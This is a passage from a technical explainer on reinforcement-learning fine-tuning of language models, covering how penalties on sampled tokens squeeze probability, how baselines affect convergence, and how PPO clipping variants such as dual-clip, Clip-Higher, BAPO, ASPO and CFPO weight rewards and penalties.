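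Training on a failure does not indicate what the policy should do instead. Suppose a policy answers "6" to a sum whose correct answer is "7", and its other candidates are "8", with a probability of 30%, and "7", with a probability of 1%. Penalising "6" raises the logit of "8" thirty times as much as that of "7".

The following table shows one step of size 1 on the log-probability for a policy that chooses among three tokens. The step is much larger than a real one so that the effect is visible.

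| Update | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Raise A | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Lower A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Lower B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Lower C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Lowering the probability of A, the most likely token, raises the probabilities of B and C and spreads the distribution more widely. Entropy, a measure of this spread, rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Lowering the probability of C instead concentrates the distribution, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.69. In this case A gains probability and B loses it, although B was not penalised.

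### The squeezing effect

When the update lowers C, B's logit rises by 0.3, but A's rises by 0.6. Probabilities depend on how the logits compare, so B falls behind. For a small step that penalises token y, another token v gains probability only if

$$\pi_v>\sum_u \pi_u^2-\pi_y$$

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are the same token, which is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 in the example. Penalising C sets the threshold for gaining probability at 0.46 − 0.1 = 0.36, so A, at 0.6, gains and B, at 0.3, loses. Penalising A sets the threshold at 0.46 − 0.6 = −0.14, so B and C both gain. If the favourite has a probability of 0.9 and the penalised token is very rare, the threshold is about 0.8 and only the favourite gains.

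Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They show that for a single softmax prediction, a downward update always makes the penalised option less likely and the most likely alternative more likely. The remaining options tend to lose probability, though not always. Their losses are larger when the policy concentrates its probability on a few options, as pretrained language models commonly do, and when the penalised option was already unlikely.

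For a very small step, raising a token has exactly the opposite effect of lowering it. The two differ when training repeats them. Each upward update brings the token's probability closer to one, so the factor 1 − π<sub>y</sub> shrinks and the push fades. Each downward update brings the factor closer to one, so the push on the logit gets stronger. If training lowers C three times in a row, the probabilities change as follows:

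| Downward updates on C | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

After the second update, C has almost disappeared. The third still costs B more than a third of its remaining probability.

### Experiments on squeezing

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The responses usually come from people or another model, so the rejected ones can be very unlikely under the policy. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probabilities of other texts, including paraphrases of both responses and random strings of words.

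Nearly everything Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred responses. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the policy's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised training had raised that of the preferred responses themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. A sequence of the most likely tokens is not necessarily a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect may explain why some models start repeating phrases after this kind of training.

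Training changes parameters that many responses share, so penalising one response also lowers the probability of similar ones, an effect the three-token example leaves out. Paraphrases of the rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred ones, although neither appeared in the training data. This is useful when the paraphrases are as bad as the rejected response, but it can also make a good response less likely if it closely resembles the rejected one.

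DPO raises the probability of preferred responses while lowering that of rejected ones, so these measurements alone do not prove that the downward updates caused the concentration. Ren and Sutherland got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they first trained the policy to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. The extra training makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO lowers them, which should weaken the squeezing. As expected, the other responses lost probability more slowly, and the policy's most likely tokens gained it more slowly.

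The resulting answers also improved. Two language models compared them with answers from a policy that had imitated only the preferred responses before DPO:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The policy that had also learned the rejected responses was slightly worse before DPO, so its advantage emerged during DPO. The judges disagreed about how large the advantage was, and by Claude's judgments, most of it had disappeared after six passes.

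*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that process both images and text, and links it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the policy already considers unlikely. DPO reduces the weight on pairs that the policy separates well, but often not enough to prevent squeezing. The paper therefore attributes the problem to the unregulated strength of the downward update rather than to preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* derives how squeezing builds up over successive updates. In its analysis, downward updates make prediction errors grow rapidly along directions in which the loss curves sharply.

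### Squeezing when the policy samples its own responses

PPO and GRPO train on the policy's own samples, which limits squeezing in two ways. First, they mostly penalise tokens the policy was likely to produce, and lowering a likely token's probability tends to spread probability out. Second, they rarely penalise the same unlikely token repeatedly. In the example, C's probability is about 1 in 180 after two updates, so the policy would rarely sample it again. Training on a stored dataset would repeat the penalty on every pass.

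Some risk remains, because a long response usually contains a few unlikely tokens, and GRPO gives every token of a failed response the same negative advantage. Some of those tokens may belong to good steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for each token's influence, which can identify harmful tokens before the update.

Squeezing describes the effect of a single update, which may not accumulate when upward updates act at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested this in their 2026 work on negative learning. They took the finished model's responses to held-out prompts and estimated, at earlier points in training, whether the downward part of the update would make those responses more or less likely.

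When a model trained only on responses to avoid, the downward updates consistently moved it towards its final responses. In DPO, the downward updates had no clear tendency to favour the final responses on prompts like those in training. On a related but different set of prompts, they moved the model away from its final responses early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, the upward updates moved the policy towards its final responses, and the downward updates consistently moved it away from them.

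The PPO result is particularly relevant to RLHF because those runs used a learned reward model and general chat prompts. The final responses were built from the finished model's most likely token at each position. If squeezing had dominated, downward updates should have tended to make such responses more likely, at least late in training. The opposite happened, which suggests that squeezing did not dominate in these runs. This is only indirect evidence, since the finished model's most likely tokens can differ from those of the policy halfway through training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward updates keep the policy exploring alternatives, but their measure cannot show whether those alternatives were better.

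### Probability or log-probability

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, offer a more favourable account of downward updates. They found that training on failures alone can improve mathematical reasoning, and they explain this with a softmax gradient slightly different from the one above. They differentiate the probability of the sampled token instead of its logarithm:

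$$\frac{\partial \pi_y}{\partial z_v}=\pi_y\,\frac{\partial \log\pi_y}{\partial z_v}$$

The extra factor π<sub>y</sub> makes penalties on unlikely tokens very small. It belongs in a sum over all possible responses, where it represents how often the policy produces each one. Applying it to a token the policy has already sampled counts that frequency twice.

The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in training does not have this problem. It uses PPO's probability ratio. At the first step on each batch, this ratio equals 1 and its derivative equals that of the log-probability. Their experiments therefore followed the log-probability formula at those steps, regardless of what their analysis assumes.

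Most of their conclusions do not depend on the extra factor:

- **Confident tokens barely move.** The factor 1 − π<sub>y</sub> appears in both formulas. If a wrong solution contains a word that the policy was 99% sure of, perhaps because grammar requires it, the penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01 per unit of step size.
- **Alternatives gain in proportion to their current probability.** This holds for the logits in both versions.
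- **Updates stop when the errors stop.** A policy that no longer produces a mistake gives training nothing to penalise. This follows from sampling fresh responses, not from the formula.

Their broader explanation, that penalising failures preserves the diversity of a policy's responses, does rely partly on the factor. With it, one step against C in the three-token example gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, so hardly any squeezing occurs. The log-probability formula gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. Penalising failures can still preserve diversity if most of the penalised tokens are likely, but this depends on the samples and does not hold for every update.

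Zhu and colleagues contrast their method with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probability. The bonus lowers the probability of very likely tokens even when they are correct, and raises that of implausible tokens because they are unlikely. A downward update favours alternatives to which the policy already assigns relatively high probability.

The protection for confident tokens also protects confident mistakes. Suppose a policy has two candidates, a wrong token at 99% and the right one at 1%. If training only penalises the wrong token, with a step size of 1, the right one needs more than fifty updates to become as likely as the wrong one. If training rewards the right token each time the policy samples it, three updates are enough.

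The policy samples the right token only 1% of the time. Rewarding the right token once shifts the log-odds between the right and wrong tokens by 1.98, while penalizing the wrong token once shifts them by 0.02. The average shift per sample is the same in both cases, because 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.99 × 0.02. The baseline determines whether a run gets rare, large updates from rewards or frequent, small updates from penalties.

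### Baselines that commit too early

People usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that two baselines can give updates with equal variance and still lead to different policies. The paper uses bandit problems, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among a few options (arms) with different rewards. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes variance give updates with the same variance.

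One bandit had three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the best arm 0.6% of the time, the second-best 12% and the worst 88%. Chung and colleagues ran the training fifteen times with each of four baselines:

| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum-variance baseline − 0.5 | Fast convergence, in some runs on the second-best arm |
| Minimum-variance baseline | Some runs still settled on the second-best arm |
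| Minimum-variance baseline + 0.5 | All runs ended at the best arm, sometimes slowly |
| Average reward of the current policy | All runs moved to the best arm, sometimes slowly |

The sign of the advantage explains this. Suppose the policy samples the second-best arm. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.2, so the policy will choose this arm more often and have fewer chances to discover the best one. With a baseline of 0.9, the advantage is −0.2, so the policy will choose it less often. A low baseline therefore reinforces most of what the policy happens to sample, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline keeps the policy trying alternatives for longer, which they call non-committal behaviour.

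A policy can get stuck on the worse arm of a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0. With a fixed baseline of −1, even the arm with zero reward has an advantage of +1. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the zero-reward arm in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

Suppose a policy following the same rule starts at 50% for each arm and uses a step size of 0.5. If it keeps picking the worthless arm, the good arm's probability falls to 27%, then 16%, then 9%. The chance that the policy never picks the good arm is about 24%. This chance does not approach zero with more training, because the good arm's probability shrinks too quickly to guarantee that the policy eventually tries it. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would prevent this by giving the good arm a positive advantage and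 the worthless one a negative advantage.

Chung and colleagues prove that with three arms, a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline can have a positive probability of settling on a suboptimal arm. With a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, the variance is higher, but every update favours the best arm and the policy reaches it with certainty.

These theorems concern natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. In a bandit, it changes only the sampled arm's logit, by the advantage divided by the arm's probability. Rare arms therefore receive very large updates. Penalising one arm leaves the proportions among the others unchanged, so there is no squeezing.

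The ordinary gradient, by contrast, takes smaller steps as the policy becomes certain. Chung and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches the better arm in the two-armed problem, but in practice it can stay near the worse arm for a long time. It also brings back squeezing. At the starting point of the three-armed experiment, an ordinary update against the second-best arm would make the best arm less likely too, because the worst arm is the most likely and gains the probability. A baseline between the two highest rewards still gives every sample the right sign, but it no longer guarantees progress at every step.

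For problems with several moves, the evidence comes from experiments. Chung and colleagues trained policies to move through four rooms on a grid, with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 nearby and 1 in the furthest room. Lower baselines made the policies lose entropy faster and often left them with poor rewards. With the lowest baseline, the policies reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned better rewards but had not fully converged on the best route by the end of training.

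### Why the average reward is a good baseline

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why the policy's average reward, which PPO's value function is trained to predict, works well as a baseline. The paper shows that, with natural policy gradient, subtracting this baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive as the policy becomes certain. Lower variance cannot explain the benefit, because the variance of the updates can grow without limit with or without the baseline.

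If a policy chooses one arm 99% of the time, its average reward is close to that arm's reward. With that average as the baseline, choosing the arm again gives an advantage close to zero and barely changes the policy. Without a baseline, each update would use the arm's full reward, and the arm's probability would rise quickly towards one.

The speed of this rise determines whether the policy can recover. Suppose the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t², starting at the second step. The probability of never trying anything else is then

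$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\Big)=\frac12$$

so half of all runs would stay with their first choice forever. If the chance falls only as 1/t, the corresponding product over the first T steps is 1/T, which goes to zero. Every run then eventually tries an alternative. Without a baseline, repeated choices of one arm make the alternatives vanish exponentially, which is faster than either. With the average reward as the baseline, their probability falls no faster than about 1/t. This is just slow enough, and Mei and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then reaches the best arm with probability one.

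The policy can take a very long time to reach the best arm. In one of their simulations with 20 arms and noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an arm with an average reward of 0.95, while the best arm averaged 0.97. Most of the probability stayed on that first arm for about eight million updates before shifting to the best one. The theory also assumes that the baseline is the exact average reward, whereas PPO's value function only estimates it.

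GRPO estimates the policy's average reward from the mean of a small group of samples. The average reward is a safe baseline because updates shrink as the responses' rewards become more similar, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel that shrinking. A learned reward model usually gives slightly different scores even to nearly equivalent responses, so a policy that produces only such responses still receives full-sized updates that favor some of them over others.

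## How PPO clipping treats good and bad responses differently

Clipping restrains how far a token's probability moves while PPO or GRPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. The usual limits are equally far above and below the token's starting probability, but they restrict rewards and penalties differently. Clipping does not limit the penalty on a token that has become more probable since sampling.

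### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO maximises the average over all sampled tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here ρ is the probability ratio (the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling) and A is the advantage. The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

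If the unclipped term ρA is the smaller one, its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by ρ. If the clipped term is smaller, it is a constant and its gradient is zero. Outside the range, there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No update |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Probability rises, weight 0.5 |
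| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No update |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Probability falls, weight 1.5 |

PPO drops a token's update once the token's probability has moved past the limit in the intended direction, so the upper limit stops only rewards and the lower limit stops only penalties. If the probability has moved the other way, PPO keeps the update.

Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, because every ratio is then 1. A run that takes one step per batch therefore clips nothing, except when small mismatches between the sampling and training software push a ratio outside the clipping range. Runs that take many steps per batch clip more. In one large mathematics run described below, each batch of responses supplied 16 updates, so clipping could affect the last 15.

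A single large step can move a token's probability well past the clipping limits, and updates to other tokens can keep changing it after it is clipped, because all tokens share the policy's parameters. The limits also apply to each token rather than to the whole response. If ten tokens of a response all reach the upper limit, the response becomes 6.2 times as likely, and if all ten reach the lower limit, it becomes about one ninth as likely.

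Schulman and colleagues chose the clipping range, ε, by testing PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. A range of 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because one task went badly wrong. Language model training adopted the same range, although the robots' policies were very different. They chose continuous movements from a bell curve, whose density has no maximum, so the upper clipping limit could stop any movement from becoming too likely. A token's probability can't exceed one, so the upper limit works differently for language models.

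### Penalties that grow with the ratio

Under the usual clipping range, PPO never gives a reward a weight above 1.2, but it can give a penalty a much larger one. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.01 when the policy sampled it, and later updates raised it to 0.5. Its ratio is now 50, so if the response is bad, PPO applies the penalty at 50 times its normal weight. The ratio can't exceed one divided by the token's original probability, so only tokens that were rare at sampling can get weights this large. Such weights are unlikely within a few small steps on fresh responses, but more likely with old responses, since the policy has had more time to change.

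Tencent researchers ran into this when they trained an agent to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system learned from games that many earlier policies had played. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that large ratios combined with negative advantages gave the updates unbounded variance. Their solution, dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit for negative advantages only:

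$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\ cA\Big),\qquad c>1$$

With c = 3 and an advantage of −1, the objective can't fall below −3. A token with a ratio of 2 still gets a penalty of weight 2, but a token with a ratio of 50 gets no gradient, because the cap removes the penalty once the ratio passes c. This happens even though the result was bad and the token has become much more likely. The next batch can still penalise the token, because sampling resets the ratio to 1.

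The method has since spread to language-model training. Code from verl, an open-source library for such training, applies this cap only when the advantage is negative (reproduced in Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

### Rare tokens have less room to rise

A limit on the ratio allows a change in proportion to the token's probability, which gives a rare token very little room in absolute terms. The table shows where the gradient stops within one batch:

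| Probability at sampling | Lower limit (ε = 0.2) | Upper limit (ε = 0.2) | Upper limit (ε = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | none (1.08) | none (1.152) |

At ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so only the gradient limits how close to 1 rewards can push it. The same is true of every token that starts above about 0.83. Penalties on the 0.9 token stop at 0.72. For a token that starts at 0.01, rewards stop at 0.012, a gain of only 0.002.

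The limits compound over successive batches. If the ratio never passes 1.2, a token's probability needs at least 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50%, even if the token appears and is rewarded in every batch. The range is also slightly tilted towards penalties, because a probability that rises by the full 20% in one batch and falls by the full 20% in the next ends up 4% below where it started (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

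*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that entropy fell quickly in early PPO and GRPO runs, until some groups of responses were nearly identical. The researchers blamed the upper limit and found that the tokens it stopped had an average probability below 0.2. They raised the upper margin from 0.2 to 0.28, a change they called Clip-Higher. They left the lower margin at 0.2 because they expected a wider one to push rare tokens' probabilities to zero.

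Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets a token with probability 0.01 reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. Rising from 1% to 50% then takes at least 16 batches instead of 22. The largest allowed increase followed by the largest allowed decrease now leaves the probability 2.4% higher than it started (1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024), whereas with the old limit it ended 4% lower (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

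In the DAPO experiments, Clip-Higher clearly slowed the loss of entropy, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and added their changes one after another. Plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME competition. Ignoring truncated answers raised the score to 36%, Clip-Higher raised it to 38%, and three further changes raised it to 50%. Clip-Higher's gain of two percentage points is less than one problem on a test of 30, although the researchers sampled each problem 32 times. The wider upper limit nevertheless became common, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on DAPO.

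### How each limit changes entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They first analysed random rewards, for which the advantage does not depend on the response and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Without clipping, the upward and downward updates would cancel on average, so any systematic change in entropy must come from clipping.

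Whether clipping raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens it affects. In a pretrained language model, one token usually has most of the probability at each position. If it has more than 83%, its ratio can't reach the upper limit of 1.2, so only rarer tokens can. Rewarding a rare token spreads the distribution, so the upper limit lowers entropy by cancelling some of these rewards. Penalising a rare token concentrates the distribution through the squeezing effect, so the lower limit raises entropy by cancelling some of these penalties.

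Park and colleagues prove both directions for a simplified policy with separate parameters for every position, after a step on a single sample. Their theorems require one token to be very dominant, with a probability of almost 99% if the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. Most positions met this condition when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Before training, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 99%, and 86% did after 360 steps. When they instead started from random parameters, where the distribution is nearly uniform, clipping hardly changed entropy.

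With both clipping margins at 0.2, training on random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. Park and colleagues measured the difference by copying a partly trained model and changing only the clipping rule for its next update. The upper limit lowered entropy two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it. This may be partly because the gradient scales with the probability ratio. For advantages of equal size, a reward clipped at a ratio above 1.2 would otherwise have had at least 1.5 times the weight of a penalty clipped at a ratio below 0.8.

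They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with correct rewards and switched off one limit at a time. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three runs. Pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct.

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
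| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit kept entropy higher and let the policy solve more problems at least once in 32 attempts (Pass@32), but it did not make a typical answer more accurate. Removing the lower limit reduced entropy and seemed to lower both Pass@32 and typical accuracy, though the three-point drop in Pass@32 is smaller than the spread between runs. Entropy still fell without the upper limit because correct rewards themselves concentrate the policy on successful answers, and clipping changes how fast this happens.

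*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies the upper and lower clipping limits in training that reuses old responses. It derives the Entropy-Clip Rule, under which entropy falls, to a first approximation, when unclipped tokens combine high probability with high advantage, or low probability with low advantage. In the paper's mathematics experiments, loosening the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, while loosening the lower limit hurt performance and made entropy collapse faster.

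These findings are consistent. Park and colleagues find that having the lower limit raises entropy ("clip-low increases entropy"), and Xi and colleagues find that relaxing it speeds up entropy's collapse. The papers are also easy to confuse because they define the setting differently. Park and colleagues set the margin ε, so a larger number means a looser lower limit, while Xi and colleagues set the limit itself, 1 − ε, so a larger number means a tighter one.

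| Change | Margin ε | Limit on the ratio | Updates on rare tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter lower limit | Smaller | Higher | Fewer penalties | Higher |
| Looser lower limit | Larger | Lower | More penalties | Lower |
| Tighter upper limit | Smaller | Lower | Fewer rewards | Lower |
| Looser upper limit | Larger | Higher | More rewards | Higher |

The two sets of findings agree in all four rows.

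These studies rewarded correct answers, and a varied policy helps there because a new approach might solve a hard problem. In RLHF, the designer may want the penalties that the lower limit cancels. Suppose a token that opens a harmful answer has a probability of 5%. If its ratio never falls below 0.8, at least 23 batches must penalise the token before its probability reaches 0.035%, the rate in the earlier worked example. A tighter lower limit keeps the policy more varied but removes rare harmful behaviour more slowly.

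### Limits that adjust during training

A fixed clipping range can't adjust when the balance between rewards and penalties changes. Xi and colleagues found that tokens with negative advantages outnumbered the others and contributed more to the loss. They attribute this to the policy writing longer answers to hard problems and failing more often early in training. Frequent failure explains the number of these tokens better than their total weight, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which makes the advantages of a group's responses add up to zero however many fail. Longer failed responses can still dominate the loss when it weights every token equally.

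The BAPO method chooses new clipping limits for every update. It starts with a range from 0.6 to 1.2 and measures how much of the loss comes from tokens with positive advantages. If that share is below 40%, it raises the upper limit in steps of 0.05, up to 3.0, and the lower limit in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9. Raising the upper limit lets more rewards through, and raising the lower limit blocks more penalties, so both increase the share.

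On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, BAPO outscored GRPO with both of the authors' own starting models:

| Model | Problems | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2024 | 66.9% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2025 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 2024 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 2025 | 78.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

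The gains are consistent but small for tests of 30 problems. Xi and colleagues also compared BAPO with a fixed, wider upper limit, and BAPO did better at every level of data staleness they tried, which suggests that the adjustment itself helps. Setting the target at 40% is a way to choose how much rewards should count relative to penalties, using the clipping range instead of explicit weights.

### Weights inside the range

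Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that moving the limits doesn't fix the main fault, which is that the ratio weights rewards the wrong way round. The ratio multiplies every update that clipping leaves active. Suppose a token in a successful response had a probability of 0.9 at sampling and has since dropped to 0.1. It needs a strong push to recover, but the ratio, 0.1/0.9, reduces the reward to a ninth of its normal weight. A token whose probability has already risen gets extra weight and rises further. The same weighting makes sense for penalties, because a token whose probability has already fallen gets a weaker push down and one whose probability has risen gets a stronger one.

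However, the ratio corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the tokens. For a single choice, it gives exactly the right average gradient for both rewards and penalties. Wang and colleagues argue that the ratio works mainly as a weight in GRPO, because every token of a response gets the same advantage and there is no token-level credit to correct. This argument applies less directly to PPO, whose value function gives each token its own advantage, and they leave that case to future work.

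In tests of this argument on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting every ratio to 1 gave about the same final accuracy as GRPO, and entropy fell more slowly. Instead giving every token in a successful response that response's average ratio also slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy.

The full method, Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO), keeps the clipping limits but replaces the ratio with its reciprocal when the advantage is positive. The token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 would get a weight of 9 instead of 1/9. A further cap limits such extreme weights but keeps the gradient, which the hard cap in dual-clip PPO removes.

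The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.6% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 65.0% with ASPO. The 30-billion-parameter model improved from 68.8% to 71.8%. On coding, the smaller model improved from 38.7% to 41.6%. The proposed mechanism may not explain these gains, though. The average ratio during GRPO training was only about 1.0004, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 must be very unusual. Wang and colleagues argue that small differences accumulate over many tokens and updates.

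ASPO also gives more weight to tokens whose probability has fallen since sampling, whether or not they are rare. If a token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.011, GRPO weights its next reward by 1.1 and ASPO by 0.91. Clip-Higher would let the same token keep rising past 0.012. The two changes act on different tokens, so ASPO's results do not show that the diagnosis behind Clip-Higher is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that GRPO emphasizes rewards more than penalties, whereas Xi and colleagues find that penalties dominate. The two groups measured different things. Successful responses had slightly higher ratios on average, which gives each of their tokens slightly more weight. But the loss also depends on how many tokens the successful and failed responses contain, and long failed responses can easily outweigh a tiny difference in ratios.

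### Replacing the clip with a penalty

All of this evidence on the two limits and on ASPO comes from mathematics and coding, with automatic checks or random rewards. None of the studies tested its changes with a learned reward model. Çağatan and colleagues did so for a method that removes clipping altogether, Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO). For each token, it maximises

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2$$

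The quadratic penalty comes from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024). With this penalty, the objective is highest at a ratio of 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one, the same points at which PPO's gradient stops. Past these points, CFPO pushes the ratio back toward them. The next table compares the three methods' weights on a token's log-probability gradient, at ε = 0.2 and without the caps on extreme weights. A positive weight makes the token more likely.

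| Advantage | Ratio | PPO and GRPO | ASPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.75 |
| +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −5.25 |

Like ASPO, CFPO strengthens the reward for a token that has fallen. It pulls a token's probability back once it rises from 0.01 past 0.012, so rare tokens get no extra room to grow. It also makes the penalty on a token that has risen much larger. At a ratio of 3, PPO's weight is −3 and CFPO's is −33. CFPO therefore depends on keeping ratios close to 1, which it does by weakening updates well before the ratios reach the limits. At a ratio of 1.1, a reward has half the weight it has in PPO. If training takes only one step per batch, CFPO and PPO are identical.

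On mathematics, CFPO mainly made training more stable. GRPO became unstable when Çağatan and colleagues reused each batch about eight times, and it collapsed in most settings at sixteen. CFPO stayed stable with more reuse, although two of the three base models trained with it also broke down at sixteen. The two methods were similarly accurate on the harder MATH500 problems, but two CFPO models did worse on grade-school problems, where they more often left answers unfinished or switched language.

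For RLHF, Çağatan and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B that already followed instructions and used a reward model trained on human preferences. They sampled two responses per prompt and used the leave-one-out baseline. The comparison run used PPO's clipped objective and was otherwise the same, including the KL penalty.

| Test | Before RLHF | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
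| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general-ability tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a language model as judge, and IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions. The clipped run produced increasingly long answers during training, which received higher scores from the reward model. With CFPO, answer length stayed stable. CFPO did about as well as clipping before the comparisons were corrected for length and better afterwards, and the model lost less of its earlier ability. The pattern was the same when the KL penalty was removed from both runs. The average score on the general-ability tests then fell to 50.5 with clipping and 57.2 with CFPO.

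CFPO's raw win rate is still almost six points higher than its corrected one, so some of its apparent improvement probably comes from length too. A more basic problem is that CFPO takes smaller effective steps, and Çağatan and colleagues used the same default settings for both methods without tuning either. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have protected the clipped run just as well. CFPO also changes the treatment of both rewards and penalties, so the benefit could have come from restraining upward updates, downward updates or both.

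## Giving failures more or less weight than successes

Clipping changes the balance between rewards and penalties indirectly, but a designer can also set it directly by multiplying the updates from failed responses by one factor and those from successful responses by another. Training on failures alone improved a policy almost as much as ordinary reinforcement learning in one set of experiments, but led a policy to produce garbled text in another. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, logic and coding tasks with automatic checks, so applying it to RLHF requires further assumptions.

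### Counting the weight on each side

Decugis and colleagues compare weighting rules by splitting the update for a prompt into two parts. Suppose a share p of the responses succeeds, each success has weight w<sub>S</sub> and each failure has weight −w<sub>F</sub>. The average update is then

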